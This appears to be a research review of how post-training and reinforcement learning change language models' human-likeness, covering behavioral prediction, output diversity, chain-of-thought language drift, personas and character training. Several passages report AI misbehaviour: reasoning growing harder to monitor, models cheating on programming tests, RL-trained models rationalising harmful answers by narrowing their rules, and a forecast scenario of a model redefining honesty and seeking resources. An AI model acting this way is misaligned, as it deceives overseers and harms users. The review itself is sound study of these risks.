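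A model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability to what the person did next. Its score is its average loss on those responses, calculated as in pretraining, and lower is better. To score well, a model has to assign high probability to people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. A model that put the probability of accepting "seaplane" near 100% for everyone would have a very large loss on this participant. The best model in the study was a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, with an average loss of 1.557, about the same as giving every actual response a probability of 21%.

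The researchers compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions, and the base model predicted human behavior better in almost every pair. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average gap was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

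These effects are consistent but small, since psychologists conventionally call even a d of 0.2 small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.14 would mean that a random reasoning-model score was worse than a random base-model score about 54% of the time. Small differences can still add up over a session. If a post-trained model's loss were 0.02 higher per response, it would assign a sequence of 200 human responses about 1/55 the probability that the base model did.

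A model can also score badly because it is overconfident, meaning that it gives too much probability to its top prediction. Suppose 70% of people choose one option and 30% choose another. A model that predicts 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that predicts 95% and 5% has a loss of 0.93. Both models have the same top prediction, so they match people's choices equally often. Binz and colleagues therefore also checked how often each model's top prediction matched the person's response. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so overconfidence explains at most part of the gap, but the check does not measure how large that part is.

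The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned models it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, which could have widened the gap even if the post-trained models got no worse. The newest assistants may therefore predict people as well as older ones did.

Post-training reduced human-likeness in every type of experiment, but most in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the biases and rules of thumb that people rely on. A model that solves every logic puzzle poorly predicts the answers of people who often get them wrong. If they are right, part of the lost human-likeness is human error, which developers usually want to remove.

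Describing the participant to the model did not help. Adding details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses in the form of an interview changed the scores by a d of between −0.02 and 0.02. These details made little difference even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behavior.

Further training can also make a model more human-like when the training data come from people. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset, predicted people better on tasks it had not seen in training, with an average d of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true average could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. Because Centaur learned by imitating people's choices, the result does not show what RL would do if the reward favoured human-like behaviour.

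The main results also can't isolate the effect of RL, because Binz and colleagues compared only base models with finished ones. A post-trained model may still be able to predict what people would do but answer as the Assistant would. Predicting people's choices is also different from sharing their values. A model could predict cruelty accurately without being cruel, and a model that gives excellent ethical advice could be bad at predicting how often people ignore it.

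### Where post-trained models predict people better

Post-training makes models worse at predicting people in some situations but not all. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value each round. In another, a seller recommended products of varying quality to a buyer, who decided whether to trust the seller. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to choices such as "accept" and "reject", then measured how well these probabilities correlated with what people did.

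The base model did better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. Its advantage in bargaining was larger among bigger models. It remained when both models in a pair received the same plain text, so the chat format that post-trained models normally use did not cause the difference.

But post-trained models did better when there was no history to take into account:

| Decisions predicted | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
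|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing how people behave from how they think they ought to behave. Preference training rewards responses that people approve of. In simple single-round games, people often do roughly what a textbook would recommend. Their choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies from which neither player could gain by changing alone. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. Over several rounds, people start to bluff, retaliate and return favours, and base models predict this behaviour better than post-trained models do.

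Post-training changes which behaviour the models predict, but their knowledge of people probably remains. Simply losing that knowledge would have made them worse in every setting, whereas they improved in some and declined in others.

The lottery result seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training made predictions worse in every type of experiment, including gambling. A likely reason is that Psych-201 transcripts include the participant's earlier responses, which a model can use to infer how that person behaves, as it can in the later rounds of a bargaining game. In the lottery test, models instead predicted what share of people would choose each option, with no information about any individual. Base models may be better at predicting a person's choices from their earlier ones, while post-trained models may be better at predicting what people in general would do.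 The studies also scored predictions differently. The lottery test used a correlation, which does not penalise overconfidence as a loss does, and this may have helped the post-trained models.

An older study, *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024), compared three versions of GPT-3 davinci, an early large model from OpenAI: the original, an instruction-tuned version and one trained with RLHF. The tests covered subject–verb agreement, whether sentences sound acceptable, and knowledge about everyday events. The RLHF version's answers were significantly closer to people's, even in their errors, and it tended to be uncertain where people disagreed.

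This is the opposite of what Binz and colleagues found in psycholinguistics. One possible reason is that early base models were bad at recognising that a question needed an answer, so learning to answer questions may have made them more human-like on balance. Newer base models can already follow the format of an experiment, so post-training has less to add. The small gap in Qwen2 is consistent with an effect that depends on a model's generation. But Contreras Kallens and colleagues tested versions of only one model on three kinds of task, and their published abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much weight to give their result.

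### Variation between people

People differ, so a model that always gave the most typical human answer would be a poor imitation of a population. These differences are also stable. Someone who associates a word with dark green today will probably choose a similar colour tomorrow, so making the model's answers more random would not solve the problem.

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether models reproduce stable differences between people. They asked ten open models, each with 7 billion parameters, to simulate people naming the colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Each simulated person answered twice. A real person's two answers are usually closer to each other than to other people's answers. If a model's simulated people were only random samples from one distribution, two answers from the same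 simulated person would differ as much as answers from two different ones.

A second test used questions about which of two things is more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Patterns in the answers can show whether people share one concept of a finch or hold several. In the human data, the estimated probability that people held more than one concept was 43% on average for common animals and 69% for American politicians.

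Murthy and colleagues tried to create differences between simulated people by raising the sampling temperature and by giving the model descriptions of individuals, such as their age, home town and job. No model came close to human diversity. Models with preference training generally showed less diversity than comparable models without it. However, only one of the five comparisons used a pure base model, and most of the others used instruction-tuned models. The study is therefore better evidence about preference training than about all the changes made after pretraining.

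### Loss of variety at each stage of training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared the variety of responses from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Each version wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions on contested topics. Another neural network converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured the average distance between lists for the same prompt.

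The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity. "Think" is the reasoning version, "Instruct" answers without writing out its reasoning, and "RL-Zero" was trained with RL directly from the base model.

| Version | Change during SFT | Change during DPO | Change during RL | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
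| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The training data helps explain why SFT affected the two main versions differently. The SFT examples for Think came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the Think model after its SFT and regained some of the variety that the earlier training had removed. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, perhaps because Think had little left.

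On average, RL had only a small effect on diversity, but the effect varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the RL stage reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The effect also depended on the type of reward. The RL-Zero model trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and those trained to write working programs kept 88%.

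The 93% figure for RL-Zero probably understates how much RL reduces variety. The RL-Zero models answered about 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because RL had changed the model little.

Whether losing variety is a problem also depends on the task. Some of the base model's variety came from wrong answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the fall in diversity remained when the researchers compared only correct responses. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. Developers would welcome the loss of wrong programs, but they may not want a model that expresses only one opinion on a contested question. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial subjects, Think had 78% less diversity than the base model.

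The models' stories also became more varied in wording but more uniform in meaning. In Think's stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model acting as judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety in storytelling and won only about half of its comparisons. Preventing Think from writing out its reasoning did not make its final answers more varied, so the loss of variety came from training, not from reasoning before answering.

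### Comparing fiction with human stories

Without human responses for comparison, researchers cannot tell whether a less varied model is also less like people, because the base model may have been more varied than people are. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model with human fiction. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points, had every version of the model write five continuations from each point, and then compared the continuations with the original endings.

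For *The New Yorker* stories, the main results were:

| Measure | People | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Difference from human style | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style between stories, relative to people | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

On the first measure, which describes rhythm, the post-trained models moved between subjects in more even steps than human writers, who may stay on one subject for several sentences and then change it abruptly. The base model also differed from human writers on the last measure, with a style that varied six times as much from story to story as theirs did. SFT brought this variation close to the human level, and DPO then reduced it to about half. RLVR changed almost nothing on the three measures.

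The post-trained model also used much the same style for every kind of story. *The New Yorker* stories differed greatly in style from the amateur and workshop stories, by up to 0.61 on the scale in the table's second row. In the model's continuations, the largest difference between any two of the three collections was only 0.01.

Post-training brought the model closer to people on one measure of emotion and left it about as far from them on another. A classifier labelled about 20% of the sentences in the human endings as expressing conflict, compared with 47% for the base model and 7.5% after RLVR, so the share went from 27 points too high to 12.5 points too low. Emotionally neutral sentences made up 29% of the human endings, 13% of the base model's and 45% of the final model's, which put both models about 16 points from the human level. These figures come from Li, Zhu and colleagues, and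 they contradict the paper's claim that post-training left the model further from people on both measures.

Other model families moved in the same direction. Surprise, curiosity and conflict together accounted for 41% of the human sentences, 67.6% of those from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, and 38.9% of those from its post-trained version. Post-training therefore brought Qwen closer to professional writers on this measure, as it did the Llama and Gemma models in the study. The models' writing became less melodramatic but more uniform after post-training.

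The change from the base model to SFT is also hard to interpret, because the base model continued the text while the others received instructions in a chat format. DPO and RLVR both used the chat format, and there is almost no change between them. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not ask readers whether they noticed any of these differences.

In both Olmo studies, SFT and DPO had already made the model's writing more uniform before RL began, so RL had less variety left to remove. Neither study measured how well the models predict people's behavior. Testing each published Olmo 3 checkpoint, including the RL-Zero models, on Psych-201 would show whether RL also has a small effect on those predictions.

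### Languages and vocabulary in chains of thought

RL appears to have a larger effect on the text that models write before answering. The clearest early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers skipped SFT because they thought human examples of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced the model, describes a reward with two equally weighted parts. One checked the answer, and the other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right markers. Neither part depended on whether a person could follow the reasoning.

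During RL, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses grew much longer. Its reasoning became less like a textbook and was often hard to read, sometimes mixing English with Chinese. In places, though, it sounded more like a person thinking aloud. The model began to use "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step, and in one solution it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

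For DeepSeek-R1, the version intended for general use, the developers first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. During RL they also added a reward for using one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

This slightly reduced the model's performance, but the developers kept it because people found the result easier to read.

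*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models switched between English and Chinese on MATH500 problems in both languages. Mathematical notation did not count as English. With Chinese prompts, the base model Qwen2.5-32B switched languages in 14.8% of its solutions. After SFT and preference training, the figure was 8.8%. In QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family trained with RLVR, it was 77.4%. Even so, only about 4% of the words and word parts in QwQ's responses to Chinese prompts were in the other language, and it almost never switched when the prompt was in English.

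These models may differ in more than their RL training, so the researchers also examined checkpoints from another model's RL run. Language mixing increased during that run, which is better evidence that RL caused it. SFT and preference training seem to suppress mixing because their examples and rewards favour text in a single language.

The DeepSeek models fit this account less well. R1 mixed languages in 27.1% of its solutions to Chinese problems and R1-Zero in 10.9%, even though only R1 had been rewarded for keeping to one language. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may come from their sampling method, which always took the most likely next token. A later version of QwQ-32B mixed languages in 29.2% of its solutions, far less than the preview version. Its developers may have added a constraint on language, so a released model's behaviour may differ from what unrestricted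 RL would produce.

Bilingual people often mix languages, especially in speech, so language mixing alone doesn't make a model less like people. QwQ-32B-Preview used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division" in otherwise Chinese sentences, as a Chinese mathematician might. It also used set English phrases such as "Final Answer", and sometimes switched languages completely when it was stuck. Someone who knew both languages could still follow its reasoning. Because people mix languages much less in writing than in speech, RL could move a model away from most of its pretraining text while making its reasoning more like the way bilingual people talk.

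Other changes in a model's reasoning may be harder to interpret than a switch of language. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported odd vocabulary in the chains of thought of OpenAI's reasoning models. If a model gives a familiar word its own meaning, a reader can't look it up as they could a Chinese phrase. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

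### Why the language of reasoning drifts

One explanation is that answer-based rewards do not favour readable reasoning. DeepSeek had to add examples and a separate reward to make its model's reasoning more readable, which supports this explanation. But the lack of a reward for readability only explains why RL allows drift, not why language mixing increased during training instead of staying at the base model's level.

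Language mixing could increase because it helps the model solve problems. Li, Xin and colleagues tested this by preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from using English words when it answered Chinese prompts. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. Some terms are also shorter or clearer in one language than in another. For example, "undefined" is a single token for this model, while two possible Chinese equivalents take two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless".

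In the RL run the researchers examined, responses that mixed languages tended to score higher than single-language responses to the same problem, so GRPO made mixing more common.

However, blocking a language may exaggerate how useful mixing languages is. A model accustomed to switching may make mistakes when software forces it to choose words it would not normally use, even if switching did not help it reason. A person forbidden to use a familiar technical term might also lose their train of thought. A less disruptive test does support a real benefit. When the researchers guided the model with a small classifier trained to predict when a switch would help, accuracy rose by 2.9 points.

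Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. *x1* (2026) trained a model to choose which language to reason in. On a set of multilingual school mathematics problems, the net benefit was 0.26% for responses in which language mixing had increased and 0.21% for those in which it had decreased. A difference that small provides little support for the idea that mixing improves reasoning.

The drift could also be a side effect of training that contributes nothing to the answer, since GRPO reinforces every token of a successful solution, including any odd phrase. If the phrase does no harm, later updates are unlikely to remove it. The stock English phrases at the end of Chinese solutions are plausible examples, although Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that some may have come from SFT data.

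A model can also keep switching languages when doing so hurts its performance. On fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese university entrance exam, QwQ-32B-Preview did better when it could use only Chinese, probably because similar problems appear mainly in Chinese text. Without this restriction, it still switched to English. RL seems to have taught the model a habit that helps on some problems, and the model also applies it to problems where it doesn't help.

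The evidence on language mixing fits a combination of these explanations. An answer-based reward does not prevent models from switching languages, and training reinforces useless switches as well as useful ones. The benefit of switching is probably modest, since DeepSeek lost only a little performance by discouraging it.

Odd vocabulary might be harder to discourage. DeepSeek's language reward counts only how many words belong to the target language, so a chain of thought entirely in English words would receive the full reward even if the model used some of them in senses no English speaker would recognise.

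## Whether growing RL compute erodes human-likeness

Companies are putting more of their computing into RL, and some researchers expect this to wear away the human-likeness that models gained from predicting text. The argument has five steps:

1. Predicting human text gave models human-like concepts and motives.
2. RL rewards results, whether or not a person would have produced them.
3. RL makes up a growing share of training.
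4. More RL moves a model further from where it started.
5. Human-likeness will therefore wear away.

A model can move away from its base model without becoming less human-like, so distance from the base model doesn't by itself show that more RL erodes human-likeness. The argument also assumes that there are many more ways to be unlike a person than like one, so changes not tied to human behaviour will usually make a model less human-like. This is reasonable for traits that affect the reward or that RL disturbs by accident, but traits that RL leaves alone could survive any amount of it.

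### Characters learned from text

Marks and colleagues make the most developed case for human-like motives with their persona selection model. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves. On this view, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response.

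Two odd experimental results fit this account. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Another team trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

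AI systems also describe themselves as people when nothing obvious in their training would reward it. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie.

Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that post-trained models inherit much from their base models. Researchers have found a direction in models' internal states that tracks how strongly a model is acting as the Assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of the features researchers could identify were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case this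 research would overstate how much a model inherits.

The theory is also hard to test, because almost any strange behaviour could count as a poor performance of a human-like character. Models make mistakes that few people would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was wrong, and then apologised and said it was right. Marks and colleagues plausibly attribute such behaviour to the limits of the underlying model, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water may write a scientist who gets it wrong.

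A character that a model learns from its training text need not be human. Pretraining documents describe HAL 9000 and commercial chatbots, and newer documents contain a lot about earlier AI assistants. Marks and colleagues expect later models to draw on this material. A model could therefore keep imitating a character from its training text while that character became less like a person.

### Whether anything lies behind the character

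Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they describe a range of views. The "masked shoggoth" is at one end, an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could drop the act. The "operating system" is at the other end, running characters much as a computer runs programs, with no purposes at all. In between, they imagine a simple "router" that chooses which character to play. If training rewarded a model for holding users' attention, the router could keep switching characters until it found one the user liked, even though none of the characters wanted to hold anyone's attention.

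Outside a conversation, post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file. A shoggoth with goals of its own would presumably still have them without the chat format, so this counts against the strongest version of that view, though it doesn't settle where in this range models fall.

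The other observation counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor. Researchers wrote a message in which a user says that a coin toss will decide between two requests. Heads means a simple probability problem, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence announcing the result, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had made the Assistant's preferences affect even the user's text. A shoggoth that shared those preferences would behave this way, but so would an operating system in which every character had picked up the Assistant's traits.

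Marks and colleagues give two reasons why the Assistant might explain most behaviour. Post-training may teach a model little that is fundamentally new, and it may be easier for training to reuse a network's existing ability to simulate goal-directed people than to build another kind of agent. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows. The second depends on the tasks, since a human-like character suits conversation but may be a poor basis for running equipment in hundreds of factories at once.

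They add that the persona selection model did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially. This is an impression rather than a measurement, though a valuable one because they work closely with such models. Anthropic was also improving its training of Claude's character at the time, which could have offset any erosion.

### RL that rewards character

Rewards from a program that checks answers don't depend on the model's character, but developers can add rewards that do. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations to test these traits in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation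 came with criteria for a good response. They then trained one model on OpenAI's standard mixture of RL tasks and another on a mixture in which these conversations replaced 5% of the data. Both models started from the same point and used the same amount of compute.

The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations of honesty, safety and usefulness in health care, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another run, where the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

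To check that the reward caused the change, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. That model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they compared. Greater caution explains some of the gains from rewarding the traits, since the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the safety evaluations and the ordinary model refused 13.2%. But the trait-trained model still did better in 19 of 20 evaluations on cases where neither model refused.

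Scores on the same traits rose from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to GPT-5 Thinking that August and GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026. If RL steadily eroded a model's character, scores should have fallen as the amount of RL grew. But OpenAI changed many other things between these models, so the trend does not show what more RL would do by itself.

Good conduct is also different from human-likeness. People often lie and resent being corrected, so rewarding a model for honesty and for accepting correction may make it resemble a typical person less, even if its motives remain easy for people to understand. This change can be deliberate. Marks and colleagues want Claude to have some traits that are rare in both people and fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off.

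RL may also make a character harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, then tested whether they became more broadly misaligned. On one general misalignment test, the score fell by 0.36 for the model that had not been through RL and by only 0.08 for the trait-trained model. They did not test a model with ordinary RL, so any large amount of RL might have had the same effect. In their shorter account of the work, they suggest that RL can entrench characters a model already has. If they are right, more RL could preserve a human-like character, but it could also preserve a bad one.

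### What survives later training

Developers can also try to give a model a good character before RL begins by training it on documents about well-behaved AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, found that such documents affect the finished assistant even when they are added late in the base model's training. Assistants behaved badly in 13.2% of tests when the documents appeared throughout pretraining, and in 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1% of the base model's training.

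OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated the experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well and another on 230,000 in which they behave badly. A third copy saw none of these documents. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

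The documents had less influence on tests that were less like them. On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On tests of ordinary conversation, the model trained on good AI behaviour and the one trained on bad AI behaviour usually scored about the same, and neither scored below the third. On tasks where the model acted through software tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI used only one collection of documents, and notes that a larger or more varied one might have had a more lasting effect.

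In the same experiment, alignment scores in conversation improved during RL on every test except one for blackmail, even though none of the rewards concerned good behaviour. The tests don't measure human-likeness, but the result counts against the idea that rewarding correct answers must erode a model's good character.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied a more controlled case, an invented world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either to make the most money or to follow a charter of fair rules. The model learned one of these motives from documents. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions for which both motives led to the same choice of ship. When they tested it on decisions where the motives led to different choices, the model that had learned about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the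 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

The researchers also repeated the experiment on another model, using RL instead of fine-tuning. Documents about the charter had raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points relative to a control with fine-tuning, but raised it by only 8 points with RL and no written reasoning. The reward never conflicted with the charter, because both motives still favored the same ship during training. When the model could reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the profitable ship anyway, so it had retained the charter's content but gave it less weight. Choosing the cheapest ship may be easier to learn through RL than following several clauses.

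Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested RL that directly opposes a model's trained character. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with rules against causing harm and cheating on evaluations, along with preferences for American companies and certain cheeses. They then used RL to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Without the constitution training, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests before RL and 82% after 60 steps. The models trained on the constitution reached 60% at that point but had nearly caught up by 120 steps.

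The constitution still affected how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules did not apply, in one case because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. The models kept the rule against harm, but RL had taught them to interpret it so narrowly that it no longer prevented harmful answers.

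Some of the character survived outside the behaviour that RL rewarded. After a separate round of RL taught the models to cheat on programming tasks, those trained on the constitution still cheated on simple written tasks about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, but the preference for American companies often weakened, even when RL did not oppose the constitution. A trait that has little to do with the reward can erode or survive, and Khursheed and colleagues could not predict which would happen.

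The results of these studies conflict less than they first appear to, because the rewards differed. Kutasov and colleagues found lasting effects in the experiment where RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported what the documents had taught. OpenAI's rewards were neutral, and the effects lasted only in situations close to the documents. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the opposite of what the documents had taught, and the models learned it. Whether later rewards support a trait, oppose it or are neutral seems to matter at least as much as the amount of RL.

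### How large RL has become

Developers disclose little about how they divide compute between pretraining and RL. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining, but it did not publish the underlying figures. DeepSeek has been more open, reporting about 147,000 GPU-hours for training R1-Zero and R1, including the preparation of fine-tuning data. That is between 5% and 6% of the roughly 2.7 million GPU-hours it reported for pretraining their base model. In December 2025, it said the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

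Statements from 2026 are less precise. Kutasov and colleagues write that companies have begun to scale outcome-based RL in earnest, and that the mix of tasks is growing and changing quickly, but they give no amounts. RL compute is clearly growing, though its typical share of training compute at leading companies remains unknown. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget, which gives companies a reason to keep increasing it.

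RL compute cannot keep growing faster than the rest of training for long. Raising RL's share of a fixed compute budget from 5% to 50% multiplies its compute by ten, but after that it can at most double within the same budget. In May 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, similarly argued that RL compute for reasoning models, which had recently been growing about tenfold every few months, would have to slow to the growth rate of total training compute once it made up much of that total.

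Equal shares of compute also do not mean equal amounts of learning, because RL uses much of its compute to generate long responses that may each receive only a single score.

### From compute to change

Using more compute for RL need not move a model much further from its pretrained distribution. Raising a success rate from 30% to 90% requires a move of at least 0.79 nats, and reaching 100% requires only 0.41 more. The task requires no further movement after that, however much compute the developer uses.

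The training signal also runs out as the success rate rises, because GRPO gets a signal only from groups of responses that contain both successes and failures. With groups of eight, about 57% are mixed in this way at a success rate of 90%, 8% at 99%, and less than 1% at 99.9%.

Models can keep changing after they have gained most of the benefit of training, as Yue and colleagues' model did when it kept losing coverage late in training. Developers also move on from problems a model has mastered to harder and more varied ones, each of which can require further change.

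In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. He estimated that increasing RL compute about 10,000 times improves performance as much as letting a model reason 100 times as long. If so, companies may soon find further RL too expensive. But a company that continued anyway would have to apply an enormous amount of RL for each gain, with more opportunity for side effects. Ord's estimate concerns performance and does not show how far RL moves a model from its pretrained imitation of human text.

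A small amount of RL can also change a model's character greatly. Khursheed and colleagues needed only 60 steps to make gpt-oss-20b answer most of the harmful requests they gave it, and they trained a small set of additional weights instead of the whole network. The change was large because the reward acted on something the model could already do. A much longer run on geometry problems might barely change the model's character. Total compute is therefore a poor guide to how human-like a model will remain unless we also know what the rewards favour.

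### Forecasts for much more RL

AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes gradual erosion. In the story, a company successfully trains a model to be helpful, harmless and honest. It then trains the model to complete long tasks, until this training uses more compute than pretraining did. The model learns to define honesty so that a convenient phrase does not count as a lie, and to put helpfulness ahead of honesty when they conflict. It also learns to gather information and resources because these help with almost any task, and eventually it wants them for their own sake. A later model is trained even more, until its original character is unrecognisable.

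Kokotajlo expects RL to change the Assistant gradually, rather than replace it, until it no longer resembles any character in the pretraining text. The narrow readings of the harm rule in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment look very much like the early stage of this change. That experiment was artificial, though, because half of the training prompts contained the trigger that made harmful answers earn reward. Making excuses for breaking a rule is also very human behavior, so the models' characters became worse but remained human-like.

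*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), an internet forum essay, accepts that current models work roughly as Marks and colleagues describe but argues that this will not last. A model's character affects which actions it considers and which it rejects. For example, a friendly robot fetching coffee would not think of kicking a baby out of the way, and would reject the idea if it did come up. But the training text contains no real example of a kind superintelligence. A model that RL had made far more capable than any person would need new concepts, and human writing would not show how a kind character should weigh them. People extend their values to new situations through their own process of feedback and reflection. The essay argues that RL on programming and mathematics differs so much from this process that it would extend a model's values in another direction.

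A commenter replied that people who became superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Another questioned whether a model would ever face this problem, because training is gradual and there should be no moment at which the model discovers that it is superintelligent and has to guess how to behave. On this view, the motives reinforced earlier in training should mostly persist, and a model that turned against people after gaining power would already have had bad motives.

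The reply is right that nothing forces a sudden change, but gradual training does not guarantee that traits persist. Many small updates can add up to a large change, as they did over dozens of steps in Khursheed and colleagues' models. Persistence is more plausible when developers keep rewarding the traits they want, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did, and when other rewards do not work against those traits. The essay's prediction is hard to assess now because it concerns models that need concepts people do not have.

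*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* (2026), a short forum post from April, proposes that the amount of RL determines which account is right. In its example, a model has learned to predict three people: Larry, who is rude; Bob, who is polite; and Alice, who is clever and honest. SFT makes the model write more like Bob and Alice. Weak RL may do much the same, but strong RL favours whatever earns reward, even if none of the three would have done it. The post's evidence that strong RL does more than choose between characters is that models' reasoning becomes harder for people to read.

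That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person may write notes that nobody else can read and still have ordinary motives. Researchers also found that language mixing increased during a training run, with no sign of a point where the model became a different kind of system. The post doesn't say where such a transition would occur or how to measure it.

### What researchers could look for

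Few of these positions come with a proposed test, but each implies something that researchers could observe as RL grows.

| Position | What it implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant remains a character from text | New habits spread to whatever else a person with those habits would do, and few new internal features appear | Goal-directed behaviour that no human or fictional character would explain, driven by features absent from the base model |
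| RL gradually distorts the Assistant | The model keeps the same words for its values but applies them to fewer and fewer cases | A long run on difficult tasks in which rules keep their original meaning |
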